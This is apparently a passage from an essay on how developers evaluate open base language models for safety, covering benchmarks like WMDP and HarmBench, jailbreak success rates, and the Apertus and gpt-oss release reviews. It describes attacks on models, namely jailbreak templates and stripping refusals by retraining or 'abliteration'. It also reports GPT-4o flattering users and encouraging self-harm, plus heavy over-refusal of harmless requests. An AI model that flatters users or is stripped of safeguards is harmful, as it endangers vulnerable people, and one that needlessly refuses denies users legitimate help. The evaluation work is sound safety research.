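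ToxiGen is much less useful here than its name suggests, because the version that evaluators commonly run tests whether a model recognises hateful statements, not whether it writes them. The dataset consists of machine-written statements about minority groups, some hateful and some harmless, and many of the hateful ones contain no slurs. The model reads a statement followed by a question about whether it is hateful, and the program compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Xu and colleagues describe a higher score as less toxic, but a model could be good at recognising hateful statements and still write plenty of them.

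Random guessing would score about 50%. Olmo 3 7B scores 58.8% as a base model, while the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 1.5 8B score 43.0% and 42.7%. Scores below chance more likely mean that a model gives the same answer to almost every statement than that it is unusually hateful. After post-training, Apertus 1.5 8B scores 81.8%, and much of that gain may come from learning to answer questions.

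BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, tests for stereotypes with questions about short scenes, each with three possible answers. A scene might describe a grandfather and his grandson trying to book a taxi on a phone, followed by a question about which of them was bad with technology. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model that picks the grandfather may be relying on a stereotype. A second version of the scene adds the missing information, and the model has to use it even if it goes against the stereotype.

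Likelihood scoring makes BBQ usable on base models. The 8B-class base models in the Apertus report score between 56.7% and 63.0%, compared with 33% for guessing. A single accuracy figure doesn't show why a model makes errors. If a model also fails the disambiguated questions, where the text gives the answer, it probably can't follow the scene, and its errors on the ambiguous questions are poor evidence of bias. An evaluator should therefore report accuracy on the two kinds of question separately.

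WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is the most informative of the five about hazardous capability. It has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless, so models rarely refuse to answer them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reduces the influence of refusals further with likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the first token of the response. This gives an answer even if the model would have begun with "I'm sorry".

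With four options, a model that knows nothing should score about 25%. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy will be k + (1 − k)/4, which gives:

k = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

Olmo 3 7B scores 54.5% on WMDP as a base model, about what it would score if it had learned 39% of the answers and guessed the rest at random. This estimate is crude because models often rule out one or two options before guessing, but it shows that a model can score 50% without having learned half the answers.

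A high WMDP score is far from proof that a model is dangerous. The questions test knowledge related to weapons, but someone trying to make a weapon would also need materials, laboratory skill and help when things went wrong. Scores also rise as models improve in general, which is one reason Xu and colleagues did not try to raise or lower them. A low score is more reassuring, provided the model could follow the question format.

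HarmBench is a set of harmful requests. A classifier decides whether each of the model's responses does what the request asked for, and the share that do is the attack success rate. Xu and colleagues combine plain requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts that people have written to get a chatbot past its refusals. Apertus 1.5 8B complied with 1.3% of the plain requests and 31.5% of the jailbreaks. For a chatbot, then, HarmBench measures both propensity and the strength of safeguards.

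A base model has no refusal training for a jailbreak to defeat. An evaluation can still use plain harmful requests to measure the model's propensity to comply under a stated prompt, but a low attack success rate is hard to interpret because the model may have refused, drifted off topic, or attempted the task and failed.

### Getting a usable answer from a base model

Xu and colleagues test post-trained models through the chat template, which adds markers for each turn, but those markers mean little to a base model. An evaluator can instead give the base model the bare request, label the request as a question, or put some solved examples before it. Each format is reasonable, so it is better to report results for several than to search for one correct format.

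Low scores often come from incompetence, such as failing to answer in the required format. In one of the image tests in the Apertus report, EuroVLM 9B had to reply with the letter of the right option, but it answered in ordinary prose about three-quarters of the time and scored 15.8%. When Xu and colleagues rescored the same responses with a program that could handle prose answers, it got 64.3%. EuroVLM is a post-trained model, and a base model is even less likely to follow formatting instructions. The same failure that makes a model look ignorant in a knowledge test makes it look safe in a test of harmful requests.

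Asking a base model harmless questions alongside dangerous ones can help distinguish refusal from confusion. If the model gives usable answers to 80% of ordinary chemistry questions but only 30% of dangerous ones in the same format, the danger is affecting its answers, unless the dangerous questions are harder. If it gives usable answers to only 30% of both, the low rate of harmful answers mostly reflects its poor ability to answer chemistry questions.

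The judge can also misclassify a base model's output. The classifiers for HarmBench and similar tests are designed to score one response to one request. A base model may answer the question, then invent another question and answer that as well. It may write a forum thread in which one person explains how to pick a lock and the next criticizes him for it. Whether the judge labels the thread harmful depends on which part it weighs most heavily. Evaluators can reduce the problem by cutting the text off where a new question begins and by giving the judge a third option, "neither answered nor refused". They should also read a sample themselves, because a judge that works well on chat answers may not work on base model output.

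According to Xu and colleagues, the default settings in evaluation software suit base models and tend to underrate post-trained ones, for example by cutting long answers short. Formatting differences can also shift scores without any visible error. The researchers therefore check each test by reproducing published scores of other open models before relying on it, which a small laboratory can do too.

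### A model that refuses more and may know more

The Apertus report includes an example of how misleading a single safety score can be. It compares Apertus with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and Ai2's Olmo 3 7B Instruct, among others. The first two rows below are for these post-trained models, and the last row is for their base models.

| Test | Qwen3.5-9B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attack success, post-trained | 1.6% | 21.0% |
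| WMDP accuracy, post-trained | 45.8% | 49.8% |
| WMDP accuracy, base | 63.7% | 54.5% |

The attacks succeeded 13 times as often against Olmo as against Qwen. The two post-trained models are only four points apart on WMDP, far too little to explain that difference, so Qwen must be much better at refusing. On this evidence, someone who wants a chatbot for the public and has no other protection in place has good reason to prefer Qwen.

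Qwen's base model appears to contain more knowledge of dangerous subjects than Olmo's. It scores nine points higher, and after correcting for guesses, the two models get roughly 52% and 39% of the answers right. Qwen's score then drops 18 points between the base model and the post-trained one, while Olmo's drops about five, which leaves the post-trained Qwen slightly behind.

Qwen has probably not forgotten that much. On Global-MMLU, a multilingual test of general knowledge, it falls only from 77.1% to 74.6%. Perhaps its post-training makes it less likely to choose the right option on sensitive subjects, or perhaps the chat format affects this test in particular. Alibaba might also have suppressed the knowledge deliberately. Further training could help distinguish these explanations, since suppressed knowledge usually comes back quickly. In any case, 45.8% is weak evidence that the knowledge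 is gone.

The first two rows are nearly irrelevant to base models. Qwen's base model has none of the refusals behind the 1.6%, but it does have whatever knowledge is behind the 63.7%. The HarmBench result for Olmo 3 7B Instruct also can't be used to judge Olmo 3 Base.

### As-is and worst-case evaluation

An as-is evaluation tests a model as released, with no safeguards added or assumed. A worst-case evaluation tests what the model could do after a capable user has prompted or retrained it for harm. For a chatbot with downloadable weights, the two can give very different results because the user can remove the model's refusals.

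In practice, they can differ even for a base model, which has no refusals to remove.

A base model follows instructions poorly, so testing it as is can miss information it contains. Including harmful examples in the prompt drew more detail from Llama 2 70B, and ordinary, well-meant post-training could bring out more.

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a paper from the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should publish evaluations from before and after they add safety measures. The earlier test shows what a user could get from the model if the safeguards failed, and the later one shows whether they work. A model that passes only the later test might have good safeguards, or might be too weak to be dangerous. If it is too weak, its developer has learned nothing about whether the same safeguards will hold on a stronger model.

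Bowen and colleagues illustrate this with four chatbots. GPT-4o and o1, both from OpenAI, scored between 70% and 75% on the chemistry part of WMDP, compared with 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the questions were rewritten as openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them, while the other three, including o1 with its similar knowledge score, complied with fewer than 15%. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge in the released models, which could underestimate what a model knows, as the Qwen example shows.

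Outsiders don't have this problem with Olmo 3, because Ai2 publishes the base model and the checkpoints after each step of post-training. But FAR.AI's proposal needs a "before" version that follows instructions well and refuses nothing, and the base model doesn't quite fit that description. A model that did would give a much better idea of what a malicious user could obtain.

### The safety gap grows with the model

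Dombrowski and colleagues, also at FAR.AI, turned the comparison into a number. They estimate a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" as:

E = accuracy on WMDP × share of dangerous requests it complies with

The safety gap is E without safeguards minus E with them. To measure compliance, the researchers had a language model generate open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They removed the questions that a safety classifier rated as safe, which left 1,111. A language model then judged the answers. They tested Llama 3 models from 1B to 405B and Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B, before and after removing the safeguards with a small amount of retraining or by editing the weights.

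Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests. Without safeguards, compliance reached as much as 95%, but accuracy on WMDP hardly changed. Accuracy rose with model size, from around 55% for the 1B Llama to about 85% for the 405B. E therefore stayed below 0.05 for most of the original models, whatever their size, but grew with size in the models without safeguards, so the gap between the two also grew. The Qwen 2.5 models followed the same pattern. An evaluation of only the released chatbots would not have shown this trend.

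Under this formula, a model that knew nothing and complied with everything would still get an E of 0.25, because it would score 25% on WMDP by guessing. Multiplying the two scores also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate the danger. The trend is more believable than any single value, though it comes from only two model families.

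For a base model without safeguards, an evaluator can calculate E under a stated prompt but not the gap. The gap would add little, because in these experiments compliance was easy to obtain and the larger models were more dangerous mainly because they contained more knowledge. WMDP accuracy, which is easy to measure on a base model, captures much of that difference.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

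The most thorough published worst-case evaluation comes from OpenAI, which released two open-weight models in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether an attacker could retrain the larger model to reach "High" capability, the company's threshold for serious risk, in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. It also examines whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

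In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) modified gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to bring the model's refusals close to 0% without harming its general abilities. They then trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles.

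One biology test requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the expert baseline of 20%. Testing only the released version would have missed this knowledge. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

Wallace and colleagues also compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a model that OpenAI had placed below its High threshold. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

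Retraining gpt-oss barely improved its performance on cybersecurity tasks. The score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss hadn't been refusing these tasks, so retraining had no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too soon or mishandling tools.

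OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the model had not reached High capability in either area. OpenAI also found the marginal risk to be small, because another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the rival models, so they probably underestimated them, which makes this finding somewhat safer. But OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and wanted to release the model. Wallace and colleagues also list ways a real attacker might do better, including more data and better tools. They warn that a series of releases could add up to a large risk even if each adds little, which a marginal comparison would not show.

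They also found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, even though OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets before pretraining gpt-oss and hadn't reduced o4-mini's data in this way. O'Brien and colleagues got a clear effect by removing nearly all of the material they targeted. A developer that says it has filtered its data should therefore test whether the filter worked.

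Very few developers of fully open models could repeat the whole exercise, because the attacker's assumed budget is of the same order as the $2.75 million that Ettinger and colleagues estimate as the total cost of Olmo 3 Think 32B. A cheaper approximation would be to test Olmo 3 Instruct or Think with the refusals removed, much as the Apertus team does with its own models. Ai2 has already given these models ordinary post-training, which is much of what a base model needs before it becomes useful to an attacker. The results would give a lower bound on what someone could get out of Olmo 3 Base.

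### A minimum as-is evaluation

A small laboratory could run a useful as-is evaluation of a 7B base model on a single machine, probably within a few days, including the time to read outputs. The evaluation would need four tests.

1. Run WMDP with likelihood scoring, alongside a test of general knowledge, on the new model and on several base models that anyone can already download. A user would learn whether the release adds hazardous knowledge to what is freely available. With nearly 4,000 questions, the margin of error is about a point and a half either way. Olmo 3 7B, at 54.5%, is indistinguishable from Llama 3.1 8B at 54.3% and well behind Qwen3.5-9B, so on this measure it adds nothing.

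2. Have the model continue a few thousand prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, several times each, and report the results separately for harmless and toxic prompts. Someone building a writing tool would learn how often it might insult a user who had typed something innocent.

3. Give the model about 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones on similar subjects, in three formats: the bare request, a question-and-answer template with harmless examples, and a prompt like URIAL that describes a careful assistant. Count answers, refusals and responses that are neither. The harmless requests show how much of any apparent safety is incompetence, and a user would learn how much protection a good prompt offers. With 200 requests, a rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so small differences between formats mean little.

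4. Run BBQ and report the ambiguous questions separately from those that supply the answer. Someone who plans to build a tool for sorting job applications, for instance, would learn whether the model falls back on stereotypes when the text leaves something open.

An evaluation can leave out ToxiGen or report it as a test of whether the model recognises hate speech. The third test can use HarmBench's requests without its jailbreaks.

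The laboratory should publish its scores together with the prompts, the sampling settings, the judge and the number of attempts, so that others can repeat the tests on later checkpoints. It should also state that it has not tested what the model could do after retraining. If the WMDP score is clearly higher than that of any base model already available, skipping that test becomes hard to defend, and the laboratory should look for a partner that can run a worst-case evaluation before the weights go online.

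## What developers of open base models have evaluated and reported

Ai2 publishes its base models with a warning on the model card that users can easily prompt them into producing harmful content. The warning is true, but it applies to base models in general and contains no measurements. It doesn't show someone choosing between the 1B and the 32B model which one can provide more information about explosives, or how often either responds to innocent prompts with insults.

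Ai2's model card for OLMo-7B-SFT, a version of the first OLMo after supervised fine-tuning, describes the model as a "research artifact" whose training included no safety data. Ai2 therefore didn't set out to teach this model to refuse. Ai2's most useful source of test results is the paper on the first OLMo, which covers both the base model and the tuned versions.

### The first OLMo before and after tuning

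In *Accelerating the Science of Language Models*, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) ran two safety-related tests on OLMo 7B as a base model, after supervised fine-tuning, and after preference training.

| OLMo 7B | ToxiGen: toxic continuations | TruthfulQA: truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 81.4% | 31.6% |
| After SFT | 14.4% | 41.2% |
| After SFT and DPO | 1.7% | 52.0% |

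Groeneveld and colleagues used ToxiGen to test whether the base model would write toxic text, whereas the Apertus team uses it to test whether a model recognises hateful statements. They gave the model only the prompts meant to draw out hateful text, 500 for each group of people, and left them unchanged. The model continued each prompt up to the first line break, always picking the most probable token, and a classifier labelled the result as toxic or not.

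The 81.4% rate was measured on prompts that were hateful by design. It is still useful to someone who plans to run OLMo on text from strangers, some of whom will write such things. Readers can infer almost nothing from it about how the model continues an ordinary sentence, which the harmless prompts in RealToxicityPrompts would have measured.

The tuned models had an easier test because they received each prompt inside a chat template, with a request to complete it. This let them decline, which a base model continuing bare text rarely does. Some of the fall from 81.4% to 14.4% may come from that difference in format. The rest is more surprising, because Ai2 describes the fine-tuned model as having no safety training data. Groeneveld and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction data came partly from the outputs of other models, and OLMo may have learned some of their cautious behavior along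 with their style.

Instruction tuning doesn't always have this effect. Falcon Instruct, another 7B model, wrote toxic text in response to 70.7% of the prompts, and RedPajama's chat model did so for 46.4%. Llama 2 Chat scored 0.0%. Users therefore can't tell much about how a model will handle hateful input just from whether it is labeled "instruct" or "base".

TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite a common misconception. Each prompt included six example questions with answers before the test question, a format that a base model can follow. Two classifiers judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. An answer had to pass both tests, so evasive answers also lowered the score. That may be why Llama 2 Chat, which never produced toxic text on ToxiGen, got only 26.3% on TruthfulQA, less than the untuned OLMo.

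The main weakness of these results is that they compare the base OLMo model only with tuned models. A reader therefore can't tell whether OLMo was more or less toxic than the base versions of Llama 2 or Falcon, which were already available. The tests also did not cover hazardous knowledge.

Groeneveld and colleagues also measured how well OLMo 7B predicts text from 4chan, Gab and the "manosphere", online communities that researchers study for hate speech. They used bits per byte, the total prediction penalty over a text, in base-2 logarithms, divided by the text's length in bytes. A lower number means better prediction, which they note isn't always desirable for such text. On 4chan and the manosphere, OLMo scored close to the other models, as expected from its amount of training data.

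This kind of test suits a base model well because it uses only the model's predictions, but the scores are hard to interpret. Groeneveld and colleagues warn that superficial features, such as how short the documents are, often dominate them. A model could also predict hateful text well but rarely produce any unless prompted.

### Ai2's reasons for releasing the first OLMo

In the paper's ethics statement, Groeneveld and colleagues accept that people might use OLMo to cause harm. They argue that a stricter licence would not have removed the overall risk, because several comparable models were already available under very permissive licences. They also expect openness to speed up research on preventing harm.

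The argument was reasonable for a 7B model in early 2024, although the paper has no measurement of dangerous knowledge to support it. The nearest substitute is MMLU, a test of general knowledge. OLMo 7B scored 28.3% without example questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and 47.3% after supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have taught it some facts, but most of the gain probably came from learning to answer multiple-choice questions. The 28.3% therefore probably understates what the base model knew, and is weak evidence that it knew too little to be dangerous.

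Ai2 could have collected better evidence by adding WMDP to the tests it already ran during training. It tested the model automatically every 1,000 steps, or about every 4 billion tokens, to guide decisions about the design and the data. These tests mostly covered commonsense reasoning and used likelihood scoring, which also works for WMDP on a base model. Including WMDP in such a routine would take a developer very little extra work, and would show when in training a model acquires hazardous knowledge and how much it has by the end.

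### What Ai2 tested on Olmo 3

By the time of Olmo 3, Ai2 had a much larger set of safety tests, which it had described in *Tulu 3* (2024), its paper on an earlier family of post-trained models. The set includes HarmBench, XSTest and Do-Anything-Now. XSTest checks whether a model fails to refuse harmful requests, and also whether it needlessly refuses harmless ones that sound dangerous. For Do-Anything-Now, Ai2 inserted harmful requests from HarmBench into well-known jailbreak templates and sampled 300 of the combinations. The WildGuard classifier detects whether the model refused, and the final score is the unweighted average across the benchmarks.

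Nearly every test in this suite depends on refusal, so Ai2 had a decent reason not to use the suite unchanged on Olmo 3 Base. That reason doesn't apply to WMDP, BBQ or RealToxicityPrompts.

Ettinger and colleagues report safety results for Olmo 3 Think 32B, a post-trained model. There is no known safety result from Ai2 for Olmo 3 Base, though Ai2 may have run such tests without publishing them. Ettinger and colleagues built OlmoBaseEval, a collection of tests for base models, to guide their decisions during pretraining and midtraining. Among the abilities they set out to improve in the later stages of base training, they name maths, code, reasoning, instruction following and the use of long documents, but not safety.

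Another developer has tested Olmo 3 Base, however. Xu and colleagues ran BBQ, ToxiGen and WMDP on it when they compared Apertus 1.5 with other base models. On WMDP, the 7B model was indistinguishable from Llama 3.1 8B. These are their scores for the larger models, including K2-V2, an earlier release in the same K2 family as K2 Horizon, and Nemotron, from the chip company Nvidia:

| Base model | Openness | BBQ | ToxiGen | WMDP |
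|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Fully open | 61.8% | 61.9% | 60.5% |
| Marin 32B | Fully open | 61.2% | 50.3% | 59.5% |
| K2-V2 70B | Fully open | 62.7% | 43.2% | 59.2% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | Fully open | 58.6% | 47.2% | 55.9% |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | Open-weight | 59.5% | 45.5% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Open-weight | 63.0% | 58.6% | 70.0% |

Olmo 3 32B has the highest WMDP score of the fully open models, though its lead over Marin and K2-V2 is within the margin of error. After correcting for guesses, it answers about 47% of the questions correctly, compared with 39% for the 7B model. Qwen3.5 27B scores 60%, which suggests it would be more useful to someone looking for hazardous knowledge in an open model.

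Those scores do not show how much risk Olmo 3 added when Ai2 released it, because Xu and colleagues published them almost a year later and Qwen3.5 dates from 2026. Measuring the marginal risk in November 2025 would require comparing Olmo 3 32B with the base models available then, such as Qwen 2.5 32B. Anyone with the hardware could do this now, since all of those weights are still online, but only Ai2 could have done it before the release.

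### How the Apertus team assesses a release

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre lead the Apertus project, which released version 1.5 in October 2026 in 8B and 70B sizes. Xu and colleagues argue that most research, standards and regulation on AI safety concern deployments, where a provider offers a model as part of a running service. Such a provider can filter requests and cut off abusive users, but a team that publishes weights can do neither, so it has to assess the risks of releasing them.

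Because users can remove refusals, the team assesses a model's usefulness for dangerous purposes separately from its willingness to help. One severe and likely harm is enough to block a release, however well the model does on everything else. The team couldn't apply this rule using an average like the one in Ai2's suite, because a good score on one test offsets a bad score on another.

The team starts with post-training, which it designs to make the models safe for users who mean no harm. Only about 16,000 of the 3.7 million supervised fine-tuning examples (0.4%) demonstrate refusals. Most of the safety training comes later, through preference training and, for the 8B model, training on a published charter of principles. The team uses BBQ, ToxiGen and WMDP to guide development and holds out its other safety benchmarks so that they remain a fair check on the finished model.

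The Apertus team then runs the benchmarks, including HarmBench, on its release candidates. In HarmBench tests, jailbreaks still work on the 8B model nearly a third of the time. Xu and colleagues write that the main defence against malicious use is the models' limited capability rather than their alignment. That defence lasts only while the models stay limited, and scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, rose by about two points between Apertus 1.0 and 1.5.

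Before any release, reviewers also test every candidate model by hand in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. The safety lead then recommends for or against publication, and a serious enough finding can stop it. For threats that assume a malicious user, the reviewers test two versions of each model. They question the candidate itself over several conversations while pretending to have an innocent interest. They also test an "abliterated" copy, whose weights the team has edited to remove the internal direction that refusal depends on.

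### What the Apertus reviewers found

For chemical, radiological and explosive weapons, the reviewers imagined a moderately skilled person trying to build one at home. The abliterated models wrote recipes that looked realistic, but none that the reviewers examined contained enough information to make a weapon or went beyond what is available on the web.

The reviewers left biological and nuclear weapons out of this scenario because an attacker would need specialist equipment or materials that are very hard to get. Xu and colleagues consider such tests important for frontier models but not a primary concern for models of this size. That may be right, but it is a judgement about attackers, not a finding about Apertus. OpenAI assumed a better-equipped attacker for gpt-oss and tested it on biology. For Apertus, the only published scores relevant to biological weapons are from WMDP.

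In the tests on child sexual abuse, abliterated Apertus 1.5 complied with illegal requests no better than abliterated versions of other models of the same size that anyone can already download. This comparison measures marginal risk, which the first OLMo paper did not do.

Another test assessed whether Apertus could be used for propaganda. The reviewers had it write social media posts and short articles in several less widely spoken languages, then checked whether free online detectors could identify the text as machine-written, which they could. This criterion is questionable because most people never run the posts they read through a detector, and text can persuade them even if a detector would have identified it.

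The team also gave outside organisations early access to its models, including the abliterated ones. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security company, tested how the models could be used for hacking. Spiez Laboratory, part of the Swiss civil protection office, received access to test them on weapons, and the defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus received access to assess overall risk. This is much better than a developer checking only its own work, because these evaluators have relevant expertise and did not build the models.

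Orange Cyberdefense found the Apertus models of limited use to hackers and significantly weaker than other common open-weight models, partly because they didn't format their output reliably enough to automate an attack. Further training can often fix formatting, so this weakness gives little long-term protection. The test used abliteration, which removes refusals but teaches the model nothing new, so it didn't go as far as OpenAI's test, which retrained gpt-oss on biology and hacking.

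Outsiders can check only some of this. The team withholds its manual test criteria because they could help someone with bad intentions, though it offers the review report on request. The published account summarises the findings in a few sentences per threat and gives no separate results from Spiez Laboratory. Withholding detailed weapons questions is sensible, but the team could publish the number of questions, the number of reviewers and the standard for blocking a release without helping anyone build a weapon. Without those details, readers have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

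Xu and colleagues publish a comparison of their tests with two standard lists of AI risks, and they mark the gaps. For instance, they tested only part of the area of suicide and self-harm, and they didn't finish adding a benchmark on how people relate to AI systems. Disclosing these gaps has no drawback for a developer beyond some embarrassment, and a user who plans to build a counselling tool can see that they will have to test it themselves.

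### The separately released base checkpoints

The Apertus team publishes the 8B and 70B base models as separate downloads, so a user can skip the post-trained versions. It ran BBQ, ToxiGen and WMDP on both base models. Its evaluation suite also includes RealToxicityPrompts and the multilingual PolyGloToxicityPrompts, in which the model simply continues a text. These two tests would suit a base model well, but the team reported their results only for the post-trained models.

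It is unclear whether the base checkpoints went through the manual review. Xu and colleagues describe a review of every "release candidate". They appear to mean the tuned models, because the reviewers held long conversations with the candidates and removed their refusals, steps that make little sense for a base model.

The abliterated models are probably a good substitute for the base models when testing for dangerous knowledge, because they started from the same weights and follow instructions better. They would be a poor substitute if post-training had removed or hidden that knowledge. This may have happened with Qwen, whose WMDP score dropped after post-training. Apertus's scores did not drop, with the 8B model going from 53.2% to 53.5% after post-training and the 70B model from 55.9% to 56.7%.

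On a set of requests that sound harmful but are mostly harmless, however, the 8B refused 3.6% after supervised fine-tuning and 81.5% at the end of alignment training. Together, the two sets of scores are good evidence that alignment training changed what the model would say but not its knowledge. Users can therefore learn a fair amount about the base models' knowledge from the review of the abliterated models, but very little about what the base models will write when nobody is trying to misuse them.

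### Other developers, past and present

Developers were publishing safety results for base models before chatbots became common. In 2022, Meta tested its 175B model OPT for stereotypes and toxicity, and reported that it produced toxic text more often than GPT-3. The BigScience project tested BLOOM for stereotypes in English and French the same year. In 2023, EleutherAI changed the pronouns in part of Pythia's training data and measured the effect on gender bias. Meta also ran ToxiGen and TruthfulQA on the pretrained Llama 2 models that year. The 7B model wrote toxic text for about 21% of the ToxiGen prompts. This figure can't be compared with OLMo's 81.4%, because Groeneveld and colleagues tested OLMo only on the hateful prompts. All of these tests concern bias, toxicity or truthfulness, which researchers worried about at the time, and none measures knowledge that would help someone build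 a weapon.

The developers of three smaller fully open projects do not appear to have reported any safety results. The projects are Marin, from Stanford; SmolLM3, a 3B model from Hugging Face; and Comma, a pair of 7B base models that EleutherAI and its partners trained on openly licensed text. Xu and colleagues included Marin in their comparison, and its 8B base model scored 54.9% on WMDP, about the same as Olmo 3 7B.

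Team size explains only part of the difference. Apertus had the backing of a national supercomputing centre and government laboratories willing to help, which a small academic group can't expect. But a developer can run WMDP and BBQ without either kind of support, and the Apertus team ran both benchmarks on rival base models as a routine part of its own evaluation.

In the table, "none found" means that no published result has come to light, and the developer may still have run tests in private.

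| Model | Date | Safety tests on the base model | Safety tests on the tuned model | Where reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 2022 | Stereotypes, toxicity, hate speech | No tuned model in the release | Meta's paper |
| BLOOM | 2022 | Stereotypes in English and French | None found | BigScience's paper |
| Pythia | 2023 | Gender bias, as an experiment | No tuned model in the release | EleutherAI's paper |
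| Llama 2 | 2023 | ToxiGen, TruthfulQA, bias | ToxiGen, TruthfulQA, bias, manual attacks | Meta's paper |
| OLMo 7B | February 2024 | ToxiGen, TruthfulQA | ToxiGen, TruthfulQA | Groeneveld and colleagues |
| Marin | 2025 | None found from the developer; BBQ, ToxiGen and WMDP by the Apertus team | None found | Xu and colleagues |
| Comma | 2025 | None found | None found | – |
| SmolLM3 | 2025 | None found | None found | – |
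| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | None found from Ai2; BBQ, ToxiGen and WMDP by the Apertus team | Ai2's safety results for Think 32B; HarmBench and others by the Apertus team for 7B Instruct | Ettinger and colleagues; Xu and colleagues |
| Apertus 1.5 | October 2026 | BBQ, ToxiGen, WMDP; unclear whether the manual review applied | Benchmarks, manual review with and without refusals, outside evaluators | Xu and colleagues |

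## Whether developers should evaluate a base model before releasing it

Ai2 could have tested Olmo 3 Base for hazardous knowledge with WMDP before releasing it. It is harder to say whether it should have, because nobody has settled who is responsible for the safety of an open model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) write in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that developers and users usually treat closed models like other products, which people expect to be safe, but that the division of responsibility between developer and user is unclear for open models.

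The case for giving the developer a share of it has four premises:

1. People can use the base model directly, without anyone adding safeguards first.
2. Nobody can undo the release.
3. The developer is well placed to test the model beforehand.
4. The results could change what the developer releases or how people use it.

The argument that developers have a duty to evaluate a base model before releasing it depends partly on the moral principle that someone who is about to expose others to a permanent risk should find out how large it is, if finding out is cheap enough. Most people accept this principle in other cases. For example, a person who gives away an old gas heater should check it for leaks, even though the heater is free and the new owner decides where to install it. The comparison is imperfect, since a leak endangers almost anyone who uses the heater, while most people who download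 a base model will never hurt anyone with it. Because the principle applies only when finding out is cheap enough, it may justify a few days of benchmarks but not a million-dollar experiment.

### Direct use and the deployment objection

Base models comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a few suitable examples, so direct misuse is possible. But testing the model may reveal little about the resulting harm, because that depends on what people do with the text. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024.

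One of their examples is phishing. A phishing email might tell someone that a project deadline is close and that they need to open an attachment. Only the attachment is malicious, and the model has no access to it, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They see the same pattern in biology. Information about pathogens is already online, and the hard parts are getting materials, growing cultures without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. Most questions an attacker would ask along the way are ordinary questions about synthetic biology. On disinformation, they cite research in which true but misleading stories increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. A propagandist could therefore make good use of a model that wrote only accurate summaries.

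Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no test can certify a base model as safe. But a duty to evaluate only requires developers to measure the model, and some measurements hold in every deployment. Olmo 3 32B, for example, scores roughly 47% on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, no matter who runs it. Someone who builds a tutoring app on it has to judge the safety of the whole app, and will do that better with facts about the model Ai2 supplied.

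The two authors' claim concerns misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to bias and toxicity. They make exceptions for output that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material. They also agree that studying the model makes sense when the problem is people relying too much on flawed legal or medical advice. They still want red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, for early warning of what attackers have become able to do. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

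The deployment objection has another weakness when applied to downloadable models. The provider of a closed model can review users' past queries and suspend accounts, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a notable advantage. When people run Olmo 3 Base themselves, no provider can do this. The remaining defences, such as email scanners and controls on laboratory supplies, are run by people who had no part in the release and could benefit from advance notice of what the model can do.

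### Irreversible release and marginal risk

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from the hosting site Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

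Ai2 could delete Olmo 3 Base from its own page, but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded it. Developers can still take weaker measures. According to Xu and colleagues, people must accept a use policy before they can get the final Apertus 1.5 models, and the team can then send them updates. The team can therefore tell deployers about a flaw but can't make them install the corrected version.

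However, a permanent release does no lasting damage if the model adds nothing to what is already available. This is the marginal-risk objection, which Kapoor and colleagues turned into a six-step framework based on how computer-security specialists analyse threats. For example, suppose that Ai2 were releasing Olmo 3 32B in October 2026, when it trails several open-weight models.

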